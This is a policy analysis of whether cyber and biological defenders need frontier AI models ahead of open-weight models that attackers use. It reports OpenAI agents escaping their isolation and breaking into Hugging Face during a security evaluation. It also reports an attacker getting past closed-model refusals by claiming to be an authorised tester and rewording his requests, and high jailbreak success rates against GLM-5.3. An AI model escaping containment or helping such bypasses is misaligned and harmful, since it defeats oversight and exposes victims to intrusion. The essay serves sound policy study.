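# Do defenders need frontier AI against attackers who use open-weight models?

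## The argument and the terms it uses

Some AI models are free to download, and anyone with a copy can run it on private hardware, where nobody monitors its use. Suppose a criminal uses one to attack a hospital. The model finds weak points in the hospital's network and writes the attack code, and the criminal encrypts the patient records and demands payment. To keep working, the hospital depends on its own security staff and on the companies that write, test and repair its software. If those defenders need AI models well ahead of the criminal's, a decision to stop building more powerful models could weaken the hospital without hindering the criminal. The same concern applies to defence against biological attack and to the detection of AI misuse.

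Hackers attack health care more than any other sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*, and the damage reaches patients quickly. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a cybersecurity incident led the University of New Mexico Health System to divert ambulances and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics. A month later, doctors in Guadeloupe postponed surgeries, suspended some cancer treatments and returned to pen and paper, according to Antoniuk's *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (2026). These cases show what is at stake whatever tools the intruders had, but they are not evidence about AI.

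IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) gives a better view of the criminal's side. An affiliate of the Rhysida gang (a freelance attacker who uses the gang's ransomware) left a server open to the internet. On it, researchers at the security firm CloudSEK found an AI coding agent (a program that lets a model carry out long tasks in steps). The affiliate picked targets and approved sensitive actions. The agent handled reconnaissance and tooling, and it kept files on disk so that a new session could continue from the last one. Most attempts failed. The successful ones used remote-access gateways that accepted leaked passwords, a management service that still had its default password, and one unpatched flaw in an analytics program. IntelFusions does not name the model behind the agent, so the case doesn't show how well a free model would have worked.

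### Models, lag and balance

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine nearly everything it can do. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, points out that as a result, nobody can recall the weights after release, users can remove the safeguards by further training, and an attacker can work entirely offline. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use, refuse requests and ban accounts.

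The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not. The lag is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the closed frontier on a stated measure. The same model can have a short lag on one measure and a longer lag on another. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cites an evaluation in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with closed rivals on structured security tasks but did worse at discovering and exploiting flaws.

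The offence-defence balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed, relative to what defenders must spend to stop them. The phrase comes from international relations, where scholars used it to ask when rivals are likely to attack each other. It now covers several measures. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists money, the extent of damage, the power to coerce, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Relative cost fits the hospital's problem best, but it is hard to measure. Lohn had earlier shown estimates for the cost of an offensive operation that differ by six orders of magnitude.

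Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and asked how AI would affect each. He found that AI strengthens some arguments, weakens others and leaves some unchanged, and that the effect depends on who is attacking whom. For example, a bank with an overnight security team is in a different position from a small clinic, and a state intelligence service is a different opponent from a teenager with downloaded tools.

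Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Skill at finding software flaws helps attackers exploit them and helps defenders patch them first. In one US government competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Bengio and colleagues expect the outcome to depend partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards. They also note that defenders in critical sectors need assurance that a tool is reliable, which attackers can do without, and that no standard way of giving that assurance exists. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so their statements about what models can do have dated, though their reasons for uncertainty have held up better. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expressed a similar view in the *Five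 Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (US National Security Agency, 2026), saying that AI will improve defence over time but also makes attacks faster and more sophisticated.

### The argument in five steps

R Street's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New*, from a US think tank, contains a compact version of the case against slowing down. The longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the most powerful security tools, the longer they stay exposed, and attackers will press on whether or not the US slows public access to frontier models. Applied to frontier restraint, which means a deliberate limit on training models more capable than today's, the full argument goes like this:

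1. Attackers keep whatever models are already public.
2. Their free models go on improving, whatever the frontier does.
3. Defence works only if defenders' models are ahead of those free models by some margin.
4. Frontier restraint removes that margin.
5. So frontier restraint costs defenders and spares attackers.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a motivated attacker will have a copy or know someone who does. How useful these models are to attackers remains uncertain, and two security vendors' reports differ. Flashpoint's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Threats*, which covers the first half of 2026, describes criminals increasingly running automated tools on their own machines. Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives* found criminals on their forums complaining that self-hosted models were underpowered. A downloaded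 model can also become more useful after its release, because the software around it can improve. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* mentions a startup, Aisle, that pairs widely available models with such software and says it can match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability caused alarm in 2026, at finding flaws in some open-source code.

Premise 2 makes two claims, and the second is harder to establish. Free models have been improving. Aspen Digital relays an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model of June 2026, was four to seven months behind the frontier. Whether free models would keep improving if frontier models stopped depends on where their progress comes from. Some of it may come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In September 2026, the NSA, the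 FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale (NSA 2026). If distillation accounts for much of the progress, a halt at the frontier would eventually slow the free models too. The halt would slow them much less if their developers rely mainly on their own research and computing power.

This report calls the margin in premise 3 the required margin. It is how far ahead of the attackers' models, in months of progress, defenders' models must be for a given defence to work. It may be zero. For example, a second login step that makes a stolen password useless requires no AI lead. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Scott Dresen, head of information security at the Michigan hospital group Corewell Health, said his organisation assumes that attackers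 will get these capabilities and plans to withstand and recover from attacks that use them. But a lead could matter a great deal to a software company trying to find a flaw in its own product before anyone else does. The evidence on this premise therefore has to cover each defence separately: how people find and fix flaws, how they notice an intruder or a misused model, and what slows down the response to a new pathogen.

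Premise 4 depends on what exactly the restraint restrains, and on how quickly the free models would close the distance afterwards.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the premises, that attackers use free models and get little from closed ones. Uren describes a case that is evidence against this. A young man in Addis Ababa with modest skills broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was doing authorised security testing. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. An attacker like this would lose something if the next closed model were never released, but Uren thinks the loss would be small because a model such as Qwen 3.6, run locally, would now do the same job. The size of the loss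 may depend on the attacker and the difficulty of the task.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that restraint harms defence. It does not show whether the benefits of restraint outweigh that harm.

### Capability, permission, computing power and adoption

People on all sides talk about defenders "having" or "lacking" frontier AI, and the phrase covers four different things.

Capability is what a model can do when nothing restricts it. For example, a newer model might find a flaw in a hospital's patient-record software that last year's model misses. Of the four, capability is the one that further training at the frontier directly increases.

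Permission is whether the defender may use that capability for security work. A request to break into a server looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital's hired tester or a thief, so a filter strict enough to stop the thief will often stop the tester too. Developers try to get round this with trusted access, which gives vetted defenders models or permissions that the public does not get. When Anthropic first held Mythos back from general release, it gave the model to a group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, through Project Glasswing. Sha Edathumparampil, the chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida, told Becker's Hospital Review that health care appeared to be missing from the partner list, which would mean that hospitals lacked permission to use a suitable model that already existed.

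Running the model also costs money. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, treats computing power as a possible source of attacker advantage in its own right. The strongest capabilities increasingly need a lot of computation each time someone uses them. If a thorough search of one system costs $1,000, a hospital group with 400 systems pays $400,000 to search them all once, while an attacker who picks the four most promising pays $4,000. When cost is the constraint, a cheaper model could help the hospital group more than a more capable one.

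Adoption covers the staff and institutions that act on what the model produces. A list of flaws protects nobody until someone writes the patches and someone else installs them, and CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* gives that work to technical experts and the leaders of every organisation concerned. The Five Eyes statement, quoted by Cyber Daily, makes a similar point: "Success will not come from having the most tools." Hospitals find adoption hard because, as executives told Becker's Hospital Review, they can rarely take clinical systems offline, procurement is slow, margins are thin or negative, and some old platforms will never get patches. Delay is dangerous because attackers can study a security fix to learn what it repairs during the patch gap, the time between the fix becoming visible in public code and reaching users. All the confirmed break-ins by the Rhysida affiliate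 count as adoption problems.

Project Glasswing gave a more capable model, and permission to use it, to companies that already had money and large security teams. If those companies went on to fix many flaws, that success alone would not show which of the four ingredients had been in short supply.

### Limits on training, release and access

The term "restraint" also covers three kinds of limit, on training, release and access. A limit on training stops developers from making models more capable than today's. A limit on release lets them make such models but keeps them from the public, which can give chosen defenders a head start, a period when they have a capability that attackers cannot yet freely obtain. A limit on access governs who may use a model and for which tasks. Lawfare compares two examples, Anthropic's restriction of access to a small group of partners and OpenAI's tiered programme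 for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. R Street's complaint is about access. Applying it to training requires a further argument, because a training limit leaves defenders every model they already have. While the limit lasted, they could still widen access to those models, buy computing power and install patches.

A training limit would remove the defenders' future lead, and a simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on premises 2 and 3. Let *L* be the lag on the day the limit begins and *M* the required margin, both in months of progress. Let *r* be the speed at which open-weight models keep improving, where 1 means their pace has not changed. After *t* months the defenders' lead is *L* − *rt*, and a defence that needs the margin *M* stops working once *t* exceeds (*L* − *M*)/*r*.

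If open-weight models are six months behind when the frontier halts, a defence that needs a four-month lead lasts two months at their full pace, or four if the halt cuts that pace in half. A defence that needs no lead lasts until the open-weight models catch up, and keeps working after that if the limit also stops their developers from going past today's frontier. A defence that needs an eight-month lead has already failed, with or without the limit. The formula is a rough guide at best, because it puts all progress on one scale and assumes that defenders get no better at using what they have.

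## The view that defenders must stay ahead of freely available models

People who hold this view think defenders need some lead over freely available models, and often a large one. They expect attackers to get every capability eventually, so they want defenders to have it first and to use the time before attackers catch up well. The idea began as an argument about costs, before the hacking scares of 2026.

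### Why leaders find a danger first

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) worked out how falling costs affect the order in which developers acquire a capability. They write performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is what a developer spends on computing power for training and *f* is compute efficiency, which reflects hardware prices and the quality of training methods. Since *f* improves over time, the same budget buys more performance each year (the performance effect), and a given level of performance needs a smaller budget (the access effect).

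Suppose a model can break into well-defended networks once its performance passes some threshold. The developer with the biggest budget reaches that threshold first. If the cost of reaching it halves every nine months, a developer with a sixteenth of the budget gets there after four halvings, which take three years. By then the leader has an even better model. If a follower publishes its model's weights, everyone else gets the capability sooner because they don't have to pay for the training.

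Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use their better models defensively, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work everywhere, because even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Leaders also have a smaller lead over a rich state than over a lone criminal, because the state can train models much closer to the frontier. The lead also shrinks wherever extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and followers have had little left to catch up on since. Even then, leaders could still run more copies of their models than most attackers can afford.

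A limit on training would act much like one of these ceilings, except that a law or an agreement would impose it. The leaders would stop while hardware and training methods kept getting cheaper, and the followers would narrow the gap. Pilz and colleagues come close to saying this. They think a coordinated pause works while few developers can build the dangerous models, and that a long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of computing power to stop others from building them. This is an early, careful version of premise 2 of the argument against restraint.

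In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its spread, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards. Toner thinks such a regime would become more invasive and less effective every year, because helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, and the computing power needed to reach that level keeps falling. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

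Many of the measures Toner proposes for the buffer need no frontier model, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after a major attack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. In a footnote, she considers the stronger claim that a frontier model can defend against anything less advanced, and thinks it holds "to some extent in some cases." Her argument therefore supports the view less than it first appears to, because it is a case for having time to prepare, and she treats better defensive models as one of many uses of that time. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

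### The defender's window

In 2026 the idea moved from policy papers into company strategy. In an action plan that April, OpenAI said AI with strong hacking skills would almost certainly become available worldwide. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, added that attackers don't need the best models to do real harm, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). If she is right, many attackers would still have models capable of real harm even if frontier development stopped.

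In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped the systems meant to isolate them during an internal security evaluation. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by combining previously unknown flaws with leaked passwords. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described the incident as a preview of what ordinary attackers would be able to do within months. Most companies, he reasons, have old weaknesses of this kind that nobody has had time to look for. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had begun giving its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, but other developers had since released open-weight models only a few months behind. On this view, defenders need to find the old weaknesses before attackers can use open-weight models to find them.

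OpenAI's October 2026 blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, turned this into a policy programme. It describes the defender's window as a brief period in which AI gives defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage." OpenAI wants governments to require developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control, and to help pay for repairs that organisations have put off for decades.

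The window also depends on developers limiting who can use their models and when. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed the release of a stronger model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. If OpenAI had released everything to everyone at once, defenders would have had no head start over attackers who use closed models. People who believe in the window therefore have a reason to favour limits on release and access, whatever they think of limits on training.

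The blogger Scott Alexander estimates, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open-weight model for several years. If the closed models were safe and the open ones dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people and prepare. But Alexander is writing there about AI systems that try to take over, and he does not expect the lead to stop criminals. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with free models, and governments to then react, probably by banning such models. It would "shock" him if defenders with AI prevented even a small disaster.

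Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the most technical case in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. Their attacker wants money, has good technical skills and is limited mainly by a shortage of labour, which AI agents remove. Suppose an automated attempt costs $2 and one attempt in a thousand earns $5,000. The average attempt then brings in $5, so the attacker profits despite failing 99.9% of the time. Small firms with unusual software used to escape because nobody would spend weeks attacking them, but at these prices they are worth attacking.

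Zhuo and colleagues argue that safeguards won't stop an attacker who controls a model's weights, because the attacker can remove the safeguards. Even if developers filter hacking material out of the training data, the model can still work out attacks by reasoning. They therefore want defenders to build the attacking agents first. Defenders would train them inside cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems where each attempted exploit gives a clear training signal by working or failing. The attacking agents would stay inside the ranges, and developers would use records of their attacks to train separate agents that only detect and repair.

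This programme may not need a more capable general model, because the training that Zhuo and colleagues describe is specialised and could start from existing models. A limit on building larger general models might not affect it, but a limit on any model that hacks better than today's would forbid it. They consider a slowdown only as something that might happen. They concede that the worst risks might never appear if progress stalled, but they think it unwise to plan on that, partly because current models already strain existing defences. That is a good reason to prepare now, but it leaves open whether a deliberate slowdown would hurt.

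### One head start or a permanent lead

People use "window" to make two different claims. The first is that defenders need only one head start, because software and networks contain weaknesses that built up while expert attention was scarce. Once defenders have fixed them, a criminal with an equally good model will find little. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* seems mostly to make this claim. It lists longstanding bugs, excessive permissions and weak authentication, and describes turning today's advances into lasting improvements.

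The second claim is that defenders must renew their lead indefinitely, because each new free model enables attacks that the previous one could not carry out. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* leans towards this claim. It describes a "Defense Factory," in which agents continuously find, test and fix flaws so that defenders keep pace with open-weight models as they improve. The accompanying chart shows the defenders' curve climbing to meet the frontier and then rising with it. According to the caption in OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, the curves are illustrative and are not based on measurements or forecasts.

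The two claims have very different consequences for a limit on training. Suppose free models are six months behind when the frontier halts, and defenders can clear the stock of flaws in five months with the models they already have. They finish a month before attackers get equally capable models, just as they would have without the halt. If clearing the flaws takes nine months, defenders finish too late with or without the halt, unless it also slows the free models. If those models advance at half speed, they need twelve months to catch up, and the defenders finish in time. Under the first claim, then, a halt does defenders little harm and may even help them. The main exception is that a newer model might have found or repaired the old flaws faster, a loss that lasts only until those flaws are cleared.

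Under the second claim, a halt in frontier development starts to harm defenders when free models pass the level at which the frontier stopped. Attackers can then find some flaws that no halted model could find, and defenders have no better model to find them with. Defenders can download the same free model, but they get it on the same day as everyone else. The longer the halt lasts, the more such flaws there will be. Only this claim implies that lasting restraint harms defence, and only if free models do pass the old frontier.

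New software brings new bugs every day, so defenders will always have work to do. That doesn't settle the matter in favour of the second claim, because ongoing work doesn't necessarily require a permanent lead. A company sees its own code before attackers do, and can check it before release with a model no better than theirs. OpenAI counts frontier models and direct access to their own code as defenders' two structural advantages. Defenders would keep that access through any halt in frontier development.

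Evidence that better models keep turning harmless defects into dangerous ones would support the permanent version of this view, and there is some. OpenAI describes agents that remember what they learn about a system and combine several weaknesses into an attack that used to be infeasible. A defect that a company reasonably ignored this year could become part of such an attack next year. On the other side, Brockman hopes that models will write far more secure code and prove mathematically that programs are safe, which would permanently shrink the supply of defects. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, looks at the surge of critical flaws that became public in October 2026 and expects the exponential rise to level off, though only after a long time. The rise would level off if defects were running out, but his forecast is still a guess, and a pause between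 two generations of models could look the same for a while.

### How opponents of a pause use the argument

Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against both an AI treaty modelled on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States. Most of the essay is about treaties and rivalry. It points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the nuclear treaty began, and that a US halt would let other countries overtake American companies. The essay makes its defensive argument in only a few sentences. It says that hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools, and that Americans should stay ahead in finding and fixing flaws.

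The Taiwan attack supports premise 1, that attackers keep access to public models, but it doesn't show whether defenders with a better model would have stopped it. The remark about giving up tools doesn't apply to a halt in training, which would take away no tool that defenders already have. By saying "stay ahead", the essay assumes that defenders need a permanent lead but doesn't argue for it. The essay would have a better defensive argument against the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill if it considered the cost of running models. A ban on new computing power would also restrict the supply that defenders use to run existing models, which could hurt a hospital group with hundreds of systems to check even if it needs no lead over attackers.

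CEPA, a Washington think tank, does argue from defence, saying that restrictions can at best delay determined hackers and may leave defenders worse off. But it is arguing for open models and against limits on who may use a capability, so its position is closer to R Street's complaint about slow public access than to any case against a training halt. Its main example is also about access. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, the safeguards on Western commercial models blocked its attempts to use them, so it ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

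People can also oppose a pause for reasons unrelated to defence or China. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would disrupt investment and cause an AI winter from which the field might not recover.

Supporters of a halt to frontier AI development sometimes reply that they do not object to freely available models. danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues for a halt in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* because AI systems might improve themselves beyond human control. danielms considers current open-weight models too weak to do that and says their developers lack the computing power. This argument addresses the concern that a halt requires a ban on open weights. It does little to help defenders against attackers who use those models in the meantime, which danielms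 accepts as the smaller problem.

People can believe in the window without opposing a slowdown. OpenAI's blueprint is part of a programme that also includes "pacing the frontier," meaning joint action by developers and governments so that safety keeps up with capability.

### The sellers' interest

The companies that promote the defender's window also sell access to the models. In September 2026 OpenAI cited the window when it launched a programme for water utilities, local governments, community banks and other thinly staffed defenders. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* puts the subsidy at $1 billion over six months, in credits, model access, training and support. It notes that the subsidy makes defence cheaper for organisations with no security budget, and also puts OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and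 regional banking. Some of those organisations will presumably become paying customers when the subsidy ends.

However, Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks that the leading companies would also benefit strategically from pacing the frontier, even if they are sincere about it, because they would gain time to deal with the overhangs that rapid progress has left behind. A company that can profit from both urgency and delay could argue for either, so its motives are a poor guide to whether it is right.

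The claims can be checked, and some of the most useful evidence comes from the companies selling the models. To show what AI could do for a defender, Brockman asked the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to examine his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. He also tells companies that the choice of tool matters less than getting a capable one to their security teams now. The open letter recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. This advice is more believable because it goes against the short-term interest of a company with an expensive model to sell. It also narrows the claim considerably. By the sellers' own account, most defensive work can start with models below the frontier, so the argument that defenders need a lead depends on the hardest problems.

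## The view that defenders need access and use more than a lead

If most defensive work can start with models below the frontier, defenders might do well with models no better than the attackers', as long as they can use them freely and deploy them quickly. Joshua Saxe argues for this view. According to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, he was a contractor for the NSA and the US military research agency DARPA, then spent four years at Meta, where he founded the team that tested models for hacking ability. He left to co-found Abundant Security, so he may profit if defenders take his advice to adopt AI as fast as they can.

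### Saxe's case

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, written after the US government blocked the model in June 2026, Saxe says that defence was going badly before AI. He recalls that whenever an employer of his ran a test break-in, the testers reached their objectives "to an alarming degree." Organisations had more weaknesses than their staff had time to fix. Skilled attackers could already enter almost any network, so he thinks AI helps them little and defenders have more to gain. Defenders also have a stronger reason to hurry, because they are losing.

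Defenders also have some advantages, which Saxe sets out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). They far outnumber attackers and own far more GPUs, the chips that run AI models. They also control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. Saxe told ChinaTalk that Google had found and fixed thousands of bugs this way, apparently before attackers could exploit them. He thought the bugs were in the Chrome browser. None of these advantages requires the defender to have the better model.

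Saxe concludes that restricting closed models mostly takes tools away from defenders. Attackers can already train open-weight models further on hacking, so he thinks serious ones are unlikely to rely on closed models whose developers watch for abuse. He wants developers to offer frontier hacking capabilities widely, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly. He would also welcome a lead for defenders, and speaks of giving them an "unfair advantage," but he expects wide use to produce that lead.

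Some steps in this argument are weaker than others. The claim that attackers have little to gain applies to skilled teams. Saxe himself told ChinaTalk that weaker state programmes, and groups with no hacking programme, might benefit more. Lohn expects AI to lower the barrier to entry and increase the number of agents each attacker can run, so counting people may soon be a poor way to compare the two sides. A surplus of GPUs matters only if attackers are short of them, and Saxe says a machine small enough for a bedroom can already run a model fairly close to the frontier. Some attackers do use monitored services successfully, as the young man in Addis Ababa did. The point that a vendor can search its own code first is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how many attackers there are or what they can afford.

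Saxe also argues that if a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back, AI that finds such flaws should have caused a surge in break-ins. By mid-2026 he saw none. He has a good explanation: attackers more often get in by tricking people. But he also told ChinaTalk that criminal gangs adopt technology at their own pace, and that he sees no reason for a ransomware gang in Belarus to adopt AI faster than the consultancy Deloitte, so the surge may just be late. He suggests that policymakers plan for three roughly equally likely futures: nothing changes, crime gets somewhat worse, or attackers suddenly control large numbers of AI agents.

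### Why he also calls a free model the real emergency

Saxe wrote *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* soon after the Chinese model's release in June 2026. Before then, he explains, an attacker who used a frontier model left a record with its provider, which would show the attacker's methods and targets if anyone later discovered the attack. GLM-5.2 was the first widely admired open-weight model that could work through long tasks on its own, and it runs on eight high-end chips "in a warehouse somewhere," where nobody keeps a record. Saxe expects a black market to form around such models, like those for malware and stolen passwords.

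He can hold both views because he thinks the danger comes from use that nobody can observe. Nobody can recall GLM-5.2, and withholding Mythos, which runs on servers where Anthropic's staff look for misuse, does not change that and leaves defenders with a weaker tool. The emergency is therefore his reason for getting the best models to security teams, and to the companies that build their products, before attackers automate their attacks. His 1 July statement that "the sky is not falling" described what attackers had done so far, while his warning was about what they would soon be able to do.

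The warning is harder to reconcile with another of Saxe's proposals, that American developers should release stronger open-weight models. He admits that this could give attackers more capability "in the shadows," but accepts that risk because he is more worried about dependence on China. He thinks companies in democracies would face far more risk from running most of their AI on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls, and letting those models execute commands on their servers, than from extra attackers. His argument is about who should supply free models, and following it would not give a hospital any extra protection against a criminal who downloads one.

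### Computing power inside the network

Saxe compares the total computing power on each side, while Lohn makes a narrower point about where it is located. Defenders can install as much memory and computing power in their own networks as they can afford, with fast connections to whatever they want to examine. An intruder has to either run a model on the victim's machines or send data to a server elsewhere, and the extra load or traffic may reveal the intrusion. Lohn gives the example of searching a gigabyte of software for flaws. The defender can search it directly, but an intruder who copied it out at one megabyte an hour to avoid notice would need about six weeks.

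During some parts of a break-in, the defender can use a more capable model than the intruder can, even if both could download the same models. This advantage would remain if frontier training halted.

Lohn sees two limits to this idea. First, it applies only in the parts of the digital world that the defender controls, and attackers can do much of their work elsewhere. For example, they can search open-source software for flaws on their own hardware. Lohn went through MITRE's ATT&CK framework, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and found that every stage of an attack includes some tasks that attackers must do on systems the defender controls and some that they can do elsewhere. Second, the two sides do different jobs. Keeping a foothold inside a running program is not much like finding that program and shutting it down, so the side with the stronger model may still have the harder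 task. Lohn thinks researchers will have to compare the sides task by task.

An attacker can also keep the model outside and send in only short commands, which takes far less traffic than copying out software. The Rhysida affiliate's agent, for example, worked from the affiliate's own server.

### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 much of the industry signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that briefly states this view. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories and reports that Microsoft shepherded the letter, OpenAI signed later and Anthropic did not sign. Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control of their own data. On defence, it says that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats. It also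 acknowledges that modified versions of released models are hard to trace.

The word "comparable" implies that the lead defenders need is about zero. However, the letter says only that defenders need parity, and doesn't argue that parity is enough. Parity doesn't require open weights either, because a closed model that allowed security work would also provide it. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues for open weights on the grounds that a few well-resourced organisations would otherwise keep these capabilities to themselves. Andrew Ng, in The Batch's *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, and CEPA's *Cybersecurity Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands* both cite Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model after a break-in at the company. CEPA concludes that AI defence matches AI offence whenever safeguards don't get in the way, but one incident at a company full of AI specialists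 is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Many of the signatories gain from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face hosts them. CrowdStrike's signature is more interesting because the firm signed a letter in favour of open weights even though it had early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing.

### Would a free Mythos have been tolerable?

Lambert takes the view further than the letter does. In April 2026, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* on his newsletter Interconnects, he accepted that hacking was a more immediate concern than earlier, more hypothetical fears about open models. In an essay there on 6 October, he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights that April, the world would have been "more or less fine." His evidence was GLM-5.3, a free model that he considered as capable. Its weights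 had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed. He expected that an open Mythos would have caused more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a sudden jump.

On 30 October, after that month's wave of critical software flaws, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it, and that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He dropped the word "fine" and instead described a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting collapse. But he still distinguished flaws from harm. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it, and he pointed out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the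 page.

The release of GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly, because selected defenders had already been using Mythos for about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through Project Glasswing. An open release in April would have given attackers the same model before any of that work. We would expect a quiet September if Lambert is right, but also if the head start had worked. Finding a flaw doesn't repair it, though, so the head start may have protected people less than readers might infer from that number.

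Fasano and colleagues are more worried than Lambert. They work for Anthropic, which competes with free models. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. This matters most for attackers who lack the skill to retrain the model. They conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though they add that defenders can benefit too.

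### What the view implies for restraint

If parity is enough, defenders could keep up through a halt in frontier training. They would lose the improvements that new frontier models would have brought, such as more reliable agents. That loss would matter to Saxe, who hopes each security engineer will eventually have a hundred agents to find and fix problems. But he calls frontier models "only one ingredient" and says the hard work is building dependable tools around them. That work could continue during a halt.

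His own objection to a pause is practical. He told ChinaTalk that stopping to do safety research "sounds great" if all the American and Chinese labs would agree to it, but that he doesn't expect them to.

On this view, refusals do more damage because they can leave defenders behind attackers. If a hospital's closed model is six months ahead of open-weight models but won't analyse the code that attackers left behind, the hospital gets no benefit from that lead. Filters also catch harmless work. When ChinaTalk was using Claude to prepare the transcript of its interview with Saxe, the service flagged the material as related to hacking and so moved the job from Fable to the weaker Opus 4.8.

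Narrow access does similar harm, though trusted-access schemes spare the defenders whom developers admit. Saxe wants students, open-source volunteers and junior engineers to have the models too, since he expects many of the new defensive methods to come from them. He notes that academics did the early work on fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. Someone who agrees with him could support a halt in training and oppose tight filters without contradiction. But looser filters would also help attackers who still use closed models, so loosening them requires monitoring that works better than it did against the man in Addis Ababa.

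### Large firms hold most of the advantages

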